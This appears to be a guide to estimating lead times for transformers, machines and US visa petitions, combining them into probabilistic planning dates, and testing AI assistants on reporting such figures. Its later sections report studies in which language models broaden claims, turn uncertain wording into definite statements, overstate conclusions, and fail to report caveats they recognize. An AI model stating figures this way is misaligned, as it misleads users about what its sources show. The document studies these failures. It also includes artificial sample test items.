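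Lead times for power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, are long and well documented. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie surveys them regularly. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by a US government advisory council, cites the firm's averages of around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives 128 weeks for the second quarter of 2025, ten fewer than in the previous quarter. The firm has given such averages in weeks "ARO" (after receipt of order), as in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*.

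Distribution transformers, the smaller units that supply streets and buildings, averaged about 30 weeks in the same quarter of 2025, according to ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. The next table compares these averages with individual figures. The first two come from Greenville Utilities Commission's *Tabulation of Bids Received* (2026), which lists nine bids for the same 75 kVA transformer, all opened on May 26, 2026. The third comes from PSE's *North Bluff Substation* (2026), an engineering firm's letter to the city of Gladstone, Michigan, and is counted from the letter's date. The last is one US plant's figure from the NIAC report.

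| Transformer | Individual figure | Survey average | Individual figure compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenville, fastest bid | 11 weeks | About 30 weeks | Just over a third |
| Greenville, slowest bid | 48 weeks | About 30 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Gladstone, two small substation units | 60–64 weeks | 128 weeks | About half |
| One US plant making large power transformers | 5 years | 120 weeks | More than twice |

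Part of the gap comes from grouping unlike products. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) classifies lead times by transformer type, not by voltage or other specifications, so Gladstone's small units may share an average with much larger ones. The Greenville bids are also about a year newer than the average beside them. But neither reason explains why nine bids for one product on one day ranged from 11 to 48 weeks.

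Lead times can also vary between bids from the same supplier. Howard Industries bid 48 weeks for the 75 kVA transformer but 12 weeks for the larger 150 and 500 kVA units. Wesco, a distributor, made two bids for the 75 kVA unit, one at 11 weeks for $3,912 each and the other at 16 weeks for $3,200. Greenville's staff recommended the cheaper one. An assistant that reported Wesco's lead time as 11 weeks would have been quoting the bid that the utility was not planning to accept.

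Four suppliers gave the same lead time for all 14 items in the tender, which ranged from a single 750 kVA transformer to fifty units of 25 kVA. They may have used a standard figure instead of working out a time for each item.

People also cite averages long after the survey. An article by the law firm Foley that discusses prices from May 2026 still uses the second-quarter 2025 figures. An assistant should therefore give the date of the survey, not the article. It should also check for errors from converting a PDF to text. The NIAC report gives the wait for a transformer as 2 to 4 years, but a footnote number follows the 4, so the plain text reads "2 to 41 years".

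### How quotes compare with actual delivery

*Lead time forecasting for supplier management using machine learning* (Sitje and Waldschock, 2025) compares suppliers' estimates with actual deliveries at Maxon, a Swiss manufacturer of electric drives. The study sorts lead times into bands, such as 0–10 days and 11–20 days, and counts how often an estimate falls in the right one. The suppliers were right 34.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on Maxon's past orders.

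Sitje and Waldschock describe the suppliers' estimates as conservative, which suggests that many parts came earlier than estimated, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds came late. An estimate that missed its band by one day also counted as wrong. The study covers one site of one company and parts such as printed circuit boards, so the factory can't use it to correct a 20-week quote for a machine. But it suggests that past orders can be a better guide than the supplier's estimate. An assistant should ask whether the factory has bought from this supplier before, and how long those orders took compared with their quotes.

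Delivery dates that a seller's system generates automatically can also be unreliable. In *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting* (2025), the existing system's dates were right less than half the time. *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (2026) found that a system that calculates dates from transit tables and daily order cutoffs failed to predict most late deliveries. The researchers' models predicted many more of them. Giving late errors more weight improved this further, but the models then got the exact day right less often. The most likely date is therefore not the safest one to plan on. The errors in the 2025 paper were only days, though, which makes little difference for a machine that takes months to arrive.

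Machines carry a further risk because their makers depend on their own suppliers. Steinberg, who studied delays at German machine builders, points out that one missing component can hold up an assembly with several thousand parts. If a machine needs 100 bought-in components and each independently has a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Even the machine builder may not be able to predict which part will delay assembly. Steinberg's best model for this used one company's order, machine and material data. It caught 75% of the components that delayed the start of assembly, but a third of its warnings were wrong, and Steinberg judged it not yet reliable enough for practical use. An assistant that knows only the quote has far less information, so it shouldn't add its own correction and present the result as a forecast.

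### Why suppliers quote too short or too long

A short lead time can win an order. In the request from America's Central Port, lead times made up 30% of each bidder's score and cost made up 40%. A supplier could gain points by quoting an optimistic time, and the buyer would discover any delay only after signing.

The strength of this incentive depends on how the buyer chooses between bids. Greenville based its recommendations on the total cost of owning each transformer. For one 15 kVA model, it recommended a bid with a 16-week delivery over one with an eight-week delivery because the slower one cost $25 less per unit to own. A supplier gains little from quoting an optimistic lead time in such a tender.

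Quoting a long lead time protects the supplier's delivery record. Oracle's *Monitoring Supplier Delivery Performance*, documentation for a purchasing system, defines an order as on time if it arrives on the date the supplier promised, with an optional allowance of a few days. A supplier that expects to need 20 weeks and promises 24 can take three weeks longer than it expected and still count as on time. Sitje and Waldschock add that a supplier that sells express delivery also benefits when its normal lead time looks long.

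A supplier's on-time delivery rate can also depend on whether deliveries are measured against the original promised date or a revised one. Altium's *How to Improve an EMS Suppliers On Time Delivery* explains that buyers and suppliers often change the promised date after the order, and advises buyers to accept some of these changes. A machine promised for week 20, rescheduled to week 26 and delivered in week 26 is on time by the new date but six weeks late by the original. An assistant that finds "98% on-time delivery" on a supplier's website can't treat it as a 98% chance that the supplier will meet the original date.

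### Asking the supplier

Since the assistant usually can't tell from a bare number which way it leans, it should draft a request that the factory can send:

> Please quote for one machine, model and options as attached, delivered to our plant.
>
> 1. Until what date are the quoted price and lead time each valid?
> 2. Does the lead time start when you receive our order, our deposit or our approved drawings?
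> 3. How long will you need to prepare the drawings, and how soon must we return them?
> 4. Does the lead time end when the machine leaves your plant or when it reaches ours? If it ends at your plant, how long does shipping take?
> 5. Is the delivery date firm or estimated, and what compensation do you offer if you miss it?
> 6. How did the delivery dates of your last ten machines of this type compare with the dates you first promised?

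If the factory has already ordered, it can send questions 2 to 6 on their own.

The plan also needs to allow time for getting and evaluating quotes. The City of Ames' *Generator Step-Up (GSU) Transformer for Ames Municipal Energy Center* (2026) shows that the Iowa city invited bids on February 20, received them nine weeks later and expected to recommend a winner on May 26, almost 14 weeks after the invitation. The City of Pasadena, California, allowed six weeks for bids on substation transformers and received five, only one of which met its requirements. A private factory doesn't have to follow public purchasing rules and may get a quote sooner, but a lead time that starts with the order doesn't include the wait for a quote.

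Until the supplier answers, the assistant should mark the delivery date as provisional and show which parts it has assumed: "The machine should be on site 27 weeks after the order, but this is provisional. The supplier quoted 20 weeks from approved drawings, ex works. The three weeks for drawings and four for shipping are assumptions the supplier hasn't confirmed."

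## Turning the figures into a start date and a range

The factory now has figures for the petition, the interview and the machine. An assistant can't just add them up, because the interview depends on the petition but the machine doesn't, and each figure has its own chance of being too low.

### Put every figure on one clock

First, the assistant should convert every figure to the same unit and count from the same day. USCIS publishes months, the consular table uses 30-day months, and the supplier quotes weeks. The assistant should also include a row for each step without a published figure.

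The table below measures time from January 4, 2027, when the factory orders the machine and instructs its lawyer. The figures are illustrative. The 70-week figure is the published 16 months, treated as an 80th percentile, and the 27-week figure is the provisional delivery time from the supplier's quote. The other figures are invented.

| Step | Starts after | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
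| Lawyer prepares the petition | January 4 | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| USCIS decides the petition | Lawyer files it | 50 weeks | 70 weeks |
| Wait for the interview | Approval | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Checks, return of the passport, travel | Interview | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Machine arrives | January 4 | 27 weeks | 32 weeks |

The first and fourth steps have a fixed length to keep the arithmetic short.

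### Mark what runs in sequence and what runs side by side

If three independent steps each have an 80% chance of meeting their published time, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If the published times are medians, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

When steps run in sequence, this makes the plan look riskier than it is. If the petition takes three weeks longer than planned but the wait for the interview is three weeks shorter, the engineer still arrives on time.

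Delays in steps that run side by side don't offset each other in this way. An engineer who arrives early doesn't make up for a machine that arrives late, so the start date depends on whichever arrives later. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is only 36%, and with a third such test, the chance that all three do is 22%.

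### Combine the steps in sequence

To find the chance for a whole sequence, the assistant has to assume how the waits spread out. A common choice is the lognormal curve, which has no values below zero and a long tail of slow cases. Its shape follows from the median and the 80th percentile:

σ = ln(80th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 0.8416

95th percentile = median × e^(1.645 × σ)

For a step with a median of 4 months and an 80th percentile of 6, the spread σ is ln(6/4) / 0.8416 = 0.482, and the 95th percentile is 4 × e^(1.645 × 0.482), or about 8.8 months. Here 0.8416 and 1.645 are the standard normal distribution's values for 80% and 95%.

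There is no exact formula for the sum of two lognormal waits. A standard approximation, which *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) traces to Fenton and Wilkinson, replaces the sum with a single lognormal curve that has the same mean and variance. For two independent steps like the one above, it works as follows:

1. Mean of each step = median × e^(σ²/2) = 4.49 months
2. Variance of each step = mean² × (e^(σ²) − 1) = 5.27
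3. For the two together, the mean is 8.98 and the variance 10.54
4. σ of the total = √ln(1 + variance ÷ mean²) = 0.350
5. Median of the total = mean ÷ e^(σ²/2) = about 8.4 months
6. 80th percentile of the total = median × e^(0.8416 × σ) = about 11.3 months

Adding the two steps' medians gives 8, and adding their 80th percentiles gives 12. The true median is higher than 8 because slow cases run over the median by more than fast cases come in under it. Both steps are rarely slow in the same case, so the true 80th percentile is below 12.

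*Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail* (2014) warns that the approximation can be rather inaccurate, especially at the extremes, when there are few steps or the waits vary widely. An assistant that can run code should simulate the plan instead. The program picks a random length for each step, works out the finishing date and repeats this thousands of times. The 80th percentile is the date by which the plan finishes in 80% of the runs.

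A simulation's results still depend on the curve chosen for the waits. If a third of petitions get a request for evidence, the real waits may have two peaks, which a lognormal curve would miss.

### Check whether one cause could delay both steps

The calculation assumes that the petition and interview waits are independent. If a single cause drives both, a short wait at one step no longer offsets a long wait at the other. In the extreme case, each percentile of the total wait is the sum of the matching percentiles for the two steps. *Comonotonic and moment matching approximations for sums of lognormal random variables* (Huang, 2026) uses this result for financial risks.

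| | One step | Two independent steps | Two steps with one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 months | 8.4 months | 8 months |
| 80th percentile | 6 months | 11.3 months | 12 months |
| 95th percentile | 8.8 months | 15 months | 17.7 months |

A shared cause makes little difference to the median but adds almost three months to the 95th percentile. GAO's guide to project schedules gives a similar result for an invented house-building project. Linking the delays of related trades left the median almost unchanged but moved the 80th percentile from March 4 to March 9.

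The engineer's nationality could cause problems at both the petition and visa stages if they come from one of the 39 countries on the US travel-ban list. In 2026, a federal judge ruled against an indefinite USCIS hold on applications from people from those countries, according to Law360's *Judge Slams Gov't For 'Pretextual' Immigration Filing Pause*. Percentiles from past cases don't account for an indefinite hold, so the assistant should ask about nationality and report any hold separately from the range.

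### Choose the level of confidence

A date is of little use without the probability of meeting it. GAO notes that some programs treat the 80th percentile as a conservative date to promise, while others use the 65th or 55th and accept a higher risk of running late.

The factory can derive its level from its costs. Suppose it books the installation crew for a fixed day. Each week the crew waits costs $20,000, and each week that everything is ready but the crew hasn't come costs $5,000 (invented figures). The cheapest date to book is the one with this chance of being late enough:

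20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 5,000) = 80%

If both kinds of week cost the same, the answer is 50%, and the median is the right date after all.

The actual date can fall outside even a carefully estimated range. GAO simulated the building schedule of a veterans' medical center in Las Vegas and estimated a median acceptance date of March 1, 2012, with an 80th percentile of May 17. The Department of Veterans Affairs accepted the building on December 14, 2011, a date the simulation had given a 5% to 10% chance. That was still well past the original deadline of August 29. One building can't show whether the method is too pessimistic, but an assistant shouldn't present "80%" as more exact than the estimates behind it.

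### The plan with ordinary processing

For the factory, the optimistic date below has a 20% chance of being met, the planning date 80% and the cautious date 95%. Combined by the method above, the petition and the interview wait take about 46, 82 and 108 weeks respectively, and the fixed steps add seven weeks.

| Date | Chance that engineer and machine are both ready | Weeks from January 4, 2027 | Date |
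|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 20% | 53 | January 10, 2028 |
| Planning | 80% | 89 | September 18, 2028 |
| Cautious | 95% | 115 | March 19, 2029 |

The machine doesn't affect any of these dates, because it will almost certainly arrive within 53 weeks. If the factory orders it now, it will probably sit in its crate for more than a year before the planning date. The factory could delay the order by ten months with little effect on that date, but it would lose the chance of an early start.

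Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the petition. *High-Resolution Tensor-Network Fourier Methods for Exponentially Compressed Non-Gaussian Aggregate Distributions* (2026) explains that very long totals tend to come from one very long step, so this is typical of the far end of such a range. Shortening the interview wait would therefore barely change the cautious date.

### What premium processing changes

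The factory can shorten the petition time by paying for premium processing. Under eCFR's *Premium processing service*, the text of the regulation as of July 2026, the fee is $2,965 for H-1B, L, O, E and TN workers, and USCIS has 15 business days to act. Weekends, federal holidays and days when government offices are closed don't count. If USCIS received the petition on February 1, 2027, it would have until about February 23, allowing for Presidents' Day.

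USCIS can meet the limit by approving the petition, denying it, giving notice that it intends to deny it or requesting more evidence. After a request for evidence, a new period of 15 business days begins when USCIS receives the reply. Business Today's *US work visa* describes the clock as pausing and restarting, so a reader could think that USCIS has only the remaining days to act. If the request came on day 14, that would be one business day, but the regulation allows 15.

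If USCIS misses the limit, the factory has to wait longer, but USCIS refunds the fee and continues with the case. It may keep the fee if it has opened a fraud investigation. The law firm Fragomen says USCIS has increasingly exceeded the limits in recent months, according to Hindustan Times' *US visa rule change*. USCIS can also suspend the service. Paying doesn't improve the chance of selection in a category with an annual cap, such as H-1B, so the dates below assume that the cap doesn't hold up this petition.

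The factory's petition takes three weeks if USCIS doesn't request evidence and ten if it does (three before the request, four for the reply and three after it). Suppose that the chance of a request is 30% (again an invented figure) and that USCIS keeps to its time limits and approves the petition.

To find the planning date, the assistant tries different weeks until the chance that both engineer and machine are ready reaches 80%. For a lognormal step, the chance of finishing within *t* weeks is Φ(ln(*t* ÷ median) ÷ σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or NORM.S.DIST in a spreadsheet. Week 33 works out like this:

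| What has to happen by week 33 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Engineer ready, no request for evidence (interview wait of up to 23 weeks) | 98% |
| Engineer ready after a request (interview wait of up to 16 weeks) | 88% |
| Engineer ready overall: 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 88% | 95% |
| Machine delivered | 84% |
| Both ready: 0.95 × 0.84 | 80% |

The same search gives the other two dates.

| Date | Ordinary processing | Premium processing |
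|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | January 10, 2028 | June 21, 2027 (week 24) |
| Planning | September 18, 2028 | August 23, 2027 (week 33) |
| Cautious | March 19, 2029 | October 4, 2027 (week 39) |

Spending $2,965 brings the planning date forward by 56 weeks. The machine's delivery is now the main constraint. Even if the engineer were certain to be ready by week 33, the chance of starting then would rise only from 80% to 84%, so any further money is better spent on faster delivery.

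Hindustan Times' *US premium processing rule for foreign workers clears White House review* (2026) reported on December 6 that the proposal to amend the time limits has since cleared White House review. According to Mint's *USCIS premium processing rule under review*, the current limits stay in force until the government publishes the proposal, takes comments (usually for 30 to 60 days) and issues a final rule.

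### Work back from a deadline

Often the deadline is fixed and the factory needs to know when to start. Suppose installation must begin by November 1, 2027. To have an 80% chance of meeting that date with ordinary processing, the factory would have had to start 89 weeks earlier, in February 2026, so only the premium plan is still possible.

An assistant might count back from the 80th percentile of each path, which is 32 weeks for the machine and about 27 for the engineer. But then the chance that both are ready is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. For 80% overall, each path needs about 90%, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On the figures above, that takes 35 weeks for the machine and 30 for the engineer:

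- November 1 − 35 weeks = March 1, the latest day to order the machine
- November 1 − 30 weeks = April 5, the latest day to instruct the lawyer

### How much margin to add

The plan used an invented median for the petition. When an agency publishes only the 80th percentile, the factory can use that figure directly for a date with an 80% chance of being met, but the margin for a safer date depends on the median, which the agency doesn't publish. The next table shows this for the 16-month petition, again assuming a lognormal curve.

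| If the median is | The 95th percentile is | Margin above 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 10.7 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 31 months | 15 months |

No standard percentage covers all three cases. GAO advises against arbitrary percentages and says to base margins on an assessment of the actual risks. An assistant without a median should show a range like this one or leave out the 95% date.

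One objection to margins is that plans become uselessly long if everyone adds one. Pinto (1999) writes in *Some constraints on the theory of constraints* that people commonly pad their estimates by up to 200%. He cites Eliyahu Goldratt, whose "critical chain" method is based on the claim that delays pass to the next step in full, while early finishes are usually wasted. Someone who finishes early may not say so, for fear that the boss will cut the next estimate.

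Goldratt recommends planning each step at its median duration and adding one shared margin at the end, equal to half the steps' combined length. In *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, Herroelen and Leus (2000) accept the idea of protecting the plan but dispute the margin's size, since the rule could add a year to a two-year project. They simulated 110 standard test projects of 7 to 50 tasks and found that the rule can seriously overestimate the margin needed.

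They compared it with a rule that squares the gap between the safe and ordinary estimates for each step, adds the squares and takes the square root. They also recommend starting from means, because medians don't add up to the median of the total. The next table applies these rules to independent steps, each with a median of 4 months and an 80th percentile of 6 months, which serves as the safe estimate.

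| Method | Two steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add the 80th percentiles | 12 months | 60 months |
| Add the medians, plus half | 12 months | 60 months |
| Add the medians, plus the square-root margin | 10.8 months | 46.3 months |
| Add the means, plus the square-root margin | 11.1 months | 49.7 months |
| 80th percentile of the total, by the lognormal method | 11.3 months | 50.8 months |

The first two rows match only because 6 is one and a half times 4. With ten steps, summing the 80th percentiles adds more than nine months and gives a date with a 97% chance of being met, although the planner wanted 80%. The objection is therefore right about long chains, but it matters much less for the factory, where summing the 80th percentiles under ordinary processing gives 91 weeks instead of 89.

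Agency figures based on finished cases are less likely to be padded, because nobody negotiated them. A supplier's quote may already include a margin, so the assistant should ask before adding another. GAO prefers a single margin at the end, because nobody knows in advance which step will need it and people tend to work toward the later date once they have it. Finishing a step early saves time only if someone acts on it, so the engineer should be ready to book an interview on the day of the approval.

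### Set dates for checking again

GAO recommends repeating the analysis as work progresses and before major decisions. For the premium plan, the assistant can add the checks to the schedule.

| When | What to check | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Last week of January 2027 | Premium fee, time limit and availability | If USCIS has suspended the service, the ordinary dates apply |
| About February 23 | What USCIS has done | Approval raises the chance of being ready by week 33 to 82%, while a request for evidence lowers it to 74% |
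| Day of approval | The consulate's calendar | The confirmed interview date replaces the 10 and 14 weeks |
| Approval of the drawings | The supplier's shipping date | The new date replaces the 27 and 32 weeks |

A request for evidence would move the planning date back by about a week, so the factory should wait for the February check before paying a nonrefundable deposit for the crew.

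## Stating the estimate with its caveats, and testing whether an assistant does

The factory will have to recheck its three lead times as the plan goes on, so the assistant should report each figure with enough detail to repeat the lookup. Language models often leave out such details, so it is worth testing an assistant before relying on its lead times.

### The parts of a stated estimate

Suppose the factory asks about its petition on December 8, 2026, and the assistant finds the same 16 months in the USCIS tool as in the law firm's copy.

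| Part | The factory's petition | Risk if the assistant leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 16 months | The factory has nothing to plan with |
| Statistic | Published processing time, not a maximum | The factory treats 16 months as the longest possible wait |
| Office and category | Service Center Operations; Form I-129, H-1B, visa issued abroad | Nobody notices if the figure belongs to another category |
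| Date of the data | November 20, 2026 | Nobody can tell whether the figure is current |
| Date of reading | December 8, 2026 | The factory doesn't know when someone last checked |
| Link | The USCIS tool | The factory has to search for the page again |
| Caveat | Premium processing may be available | The factory plans for 2028 when 2027 is possible |

An assistant should give this figure with only the one or two caveats that would change what the factory does. Premium processing brings the planning date forward by 56 weeks, so it belongs in the answer. The published time also counts denied petitions, but the assistant should leave that out because the factory can't act on it. It should also leave out "Processing times may vary," because the factory would make the same plan without it.

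Which caveats matter also depends on the question. Someone who asks only about the petition needs to know that the visa interview comes afterward. A full plan doesn't need that caveat because it lists the interview separately.

A bad answer to the factory's question would be "USCIS takes 6 months." It names no form, office or date, so the factory can't find out where the number came from or why it is wrong. A good answer fits into three sentences:

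> USCIS lists a processing time of 16 months for your petition (Form I-129, H-1B, visa issued abroad, Service Center Operations). I checked the USCIS tool (link) today, December 8, and the estimate is based on data from November 20, 2026. Some petitions take longer, and the visa interview comes after approval. If you qualify for premium processing, USCIS will respond within 15 business days for $2,965, but the response may be a request for more evidence.

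A date calculated from several figures also needs its probability, such as the 80% chance of being ready by September 18, 2028.

### How qualifiers get lost

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts, looking for three changes that make a claim broader. The table applies each change to a citizenship application at an office whose published processing time is 15½ months.

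| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a stated share becomes a general one | "USCIS decided 80% of cases within 15½ months." | "Citizenship applications take 15½ months." |
| The past becomes the present | "USCIS decided 80% of cases within 15½ months." | "USCIS decides 80% of cases within 15½ months." |
| A description becomes advice | "The published time is 15½ months." | "Book your trip for 16 months from now." |

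The next table shows how often four of the models introduced a broader claim when they summarized 100 medical abstracts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies backfired for every model in the table except Claude. Across the whole study, it almost doubled the odds of a broad claim. Experts' summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

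Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were false, and some may have been justified. With a processing time, though, readers often need the lost words to know how to use the number. One possible cause of the broader claims is that models read general statements more broadly than their writers intended, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests.

These models are from early 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have a similar problem. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett's *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) covers long reports that seven AI systems wrote from many sources. For each main conclusion, one program collected supporting evidence from the documents the report cited, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. An automated judge then scored how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence. The table gives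 the share of conclusions the judge rated materially overstated, as a range across four sets of questions.

| System | Overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing research because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. In the newer study, the Claude models overstated their conclusions about twice as often as the two GPT models. The tasks differ, since the earlier study used single texts and the newer one used reports that combine many documents, but Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 result is still not a good basis for choosing an assistant to look up lead times.

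Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. They argue that reading full documents can reduce overstatement, but that can't fully explain the differences between systems, because Luna overstated less than most of the others.

Models also turn uncertain statements into definite ones. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarize or rewrite 1,200 medical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Without suitable instructions, the models kept the original level of uncertainty less than half the time and made about two in five statements definite. Telling them to preserve uncertain wording did not fully solve the problem. In a supplier's quote, the same error would turn "estimated delivery in week 20" into "delivery in week 20", and the factory might book its crew for that week.

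A model may leave out a caveat even when it can identify one. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions that nobody had studied. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between what they recognized and what they reported.

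Zyskind then had a program assemble each answer in a fixed form from the model's judgment and separate checks of the cited papers, and clear reporting rose from 8% to 95%. Nobody has shown that this works equally well for processing times, but it is a better approach than asking an assistant to "be accurate". The assistant can fill in each part of the estimate, check it against the page and only then write the answer.

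### What too much text costs

An assistant that includes every qualifier can make the figure hard to find. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organization, studied long answers in its work on questions about UK government services. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a language model generated 22,066 questions with expected answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's website. The questions imitate the way people ask for advice online.

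Seven of the 11 models answered 7,355 of the 22,066 questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. The models appear to have worked without web search, because the paper lists prompts with search as future work. The results therefore show how well models reproduce government guidance from their training, but provide little evidence of how well an assistant reads a live page.

A program split every answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in the expected answer. Depending on the model, answers averaged between 5 and 17 more claims than the official ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku added the most, almost 17, but also had the highest average accuracy score. Some of the longest answers repeated themselves or added loosely related information.

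The models declined to answer between 0% and 1.4% of the time, not counting answers that came with a disclaimer. Only Kimi-K2's rate clearly exceeded the error rate of the program that detected refusals. The ODI concludes that, for such questions, giving no advice is better than giving bad advice.

When the study's researchers added three sample answers to the prompt, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The drops were small, from about half a point to 4.5 points out of 100. The ODI's announcement describes this as accuracy falling when models have to be concise, but the samples may have changed more than the length of the answers.

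The score also combines two things: the share of an answer's claims that are supported, and the share of the official facts that it covers. Suppose the official answer contains four facts:

| Answer | Supported claims | Official facts covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims, both supported | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Eight claims, four supported | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages (twice their product divided by their sum). The short answer has no unsupported claims and the long one has four, yet they get the same score. A shorter answer can therefore score lower because it left something out, not because it contained more errors.

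When it states a processing time, the assistant can avoid both problems by keeping a fixed set of details and cutting everything else. If it is told only to "keep it short," it has to choose what to cut and may drop the category or the date.

Some answers in the ODI study needed a clarifying question rather than a caveat. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when. An assistant makes the same mistake if it gives a single H-1B figure without asking where the engineer is.

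### Official guidance and official data

Limiting an assistant to official text can work well. The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of an assistant that draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app over four weeks.

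Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers marked inaccurate answered only part of the question. The agency credits its data scientists and better underlying models, so the gain doesn't come only from using official text.

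Unlike the models in the ODI study, GOV.UK Chat often doesn't answer. It answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). During the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the developers let the assistant ask a clarifying question when the wording is ambiguous.

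These are the agency's own results, and they cover written guidance on subjects such as taxes, benefits and visas. Looking up a specific number in a large dataset is harder. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez of the Urban Institute, a US research organization, tested models on questions about public education and workforce data. The models explained terms well, but their answers were much worse when they had to retrieve a specific figure, such as one school's enrollment.

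A pilot by fellows at the US General Services Administration helps explain the difference. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for specific numbers from two federal collections, one on local health and one on government spending.

| What the models had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0–5%, depending on the model and the data |
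| More detailed instructions | 4.2% for ChatGPT |
| The data, in the form the agency's system would return it | About 100% |
| A direct connection to the data | 95% |

The models could read the data but couldn't find it, and better instructions barely helped. The researchers suspect this is partly because many federal websites load their figures with JavaScript. Their direct connection was a small program that turned the model's request into a query to the agency's database. They tested it with Claude Sonnet 4 instead of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the table doesn't isolate the connection's effect.

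GOV.UK Chat's developers built it around a known body of guidance, while the US models had to find one value in data that ordinary web search couldn't easily reach. The USCIS tool, with its menus, is more like the US data, so just telling an assistant to "use the USCIS website" may achieve little.

People also drop qualifiers. Mendoza and colleagues report that their connection raised accuracy from 18% to 95%. The agency's news item, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes this as an improvement "by 95%", but the rise was 77 percentage points.

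### A test for lead-time lookups

A useful test must take place while the official figure is still current. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports and put them to six chatbots over 14 days. Someone testing an assistant on processing times can do the same on a smaller scale.

On the day of the test, the tester opens each official page in a browser, selects the entry, and saves the text and a screenshot as the answer key. The tester then asks the assistant the questions and checks the official pages again at the end. If USCIS has updated an entry in the meantime, the tester should drop that question or repeat it with the new figure.

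Half of the test questions should name the office and category, and half should leave out something the assistant needs. America's DataHub's *Measuring Large Language Model Understanding of Federal Statistical Data* recommends a balance between questions from casual and experienced users. The factory's manager could ask "How long does a work visa take?", while its lawyer could ask "What is the I-129 processing time for an H-1B with consular notification?"

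The tester needs to prepare two kinds of difficult case. To test how an assistant handles a page it can't read, the tester can put up a copy of the official page that loads its figure with a script, or supply a saved copy with the numbers removed. To test how it handles an outdated source that conflicts with the official page, the tester adds an immigration guide that gives an earlier figure, because the TREK tests showed that conflicting pages can mislead a model that answers correctly when given only the right page.

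The tester scores five parts of each answer separately:

- Figure: does the number match the saved page?
- Statistic: does the answer correctly describe the number as, for example, a published time, a median or a target?
- Scope: does it give the right office and category, or ask for them if they are missing?
- Date: does it give the date of the data behind the number?
- Caveat: does it include the point that would change the user's plan?

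The table below gives three sample items and their expected answers, using figures from autumn 2026. Anyone testing later would replace these with the figures on the page that day.

| | Office named, outdated rival | Office missing | Unreadable page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "How long is Service Center Operations taking on H-1B petitions for workers who will get their visa abroad?" | "How long does a citizenship application take?" | "How long is the wait for an H-1B visa interview in Hyderabad?" |
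| Pages supplied | The USCIS entry and a guide with October's 13 months | The USCIS times for 90 field offices | The State Department's table without its numbers, and a news report on the November update |
| Figure | 16 months | 12 to 30 months, about 15½ at a typical office | 6.5 months from the news report, or no figure |
| Statistic | Published time, not a maximum | Published times, not average waits | Estimated wait for the next available appointment |
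| Scope | Form I-129, H-1B, visa issued abroad, Service Center Operations | Form N-400, all field offices | Work visas in Hyderabad, not visitor visas |
| Date | November 20, 2026 | October 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
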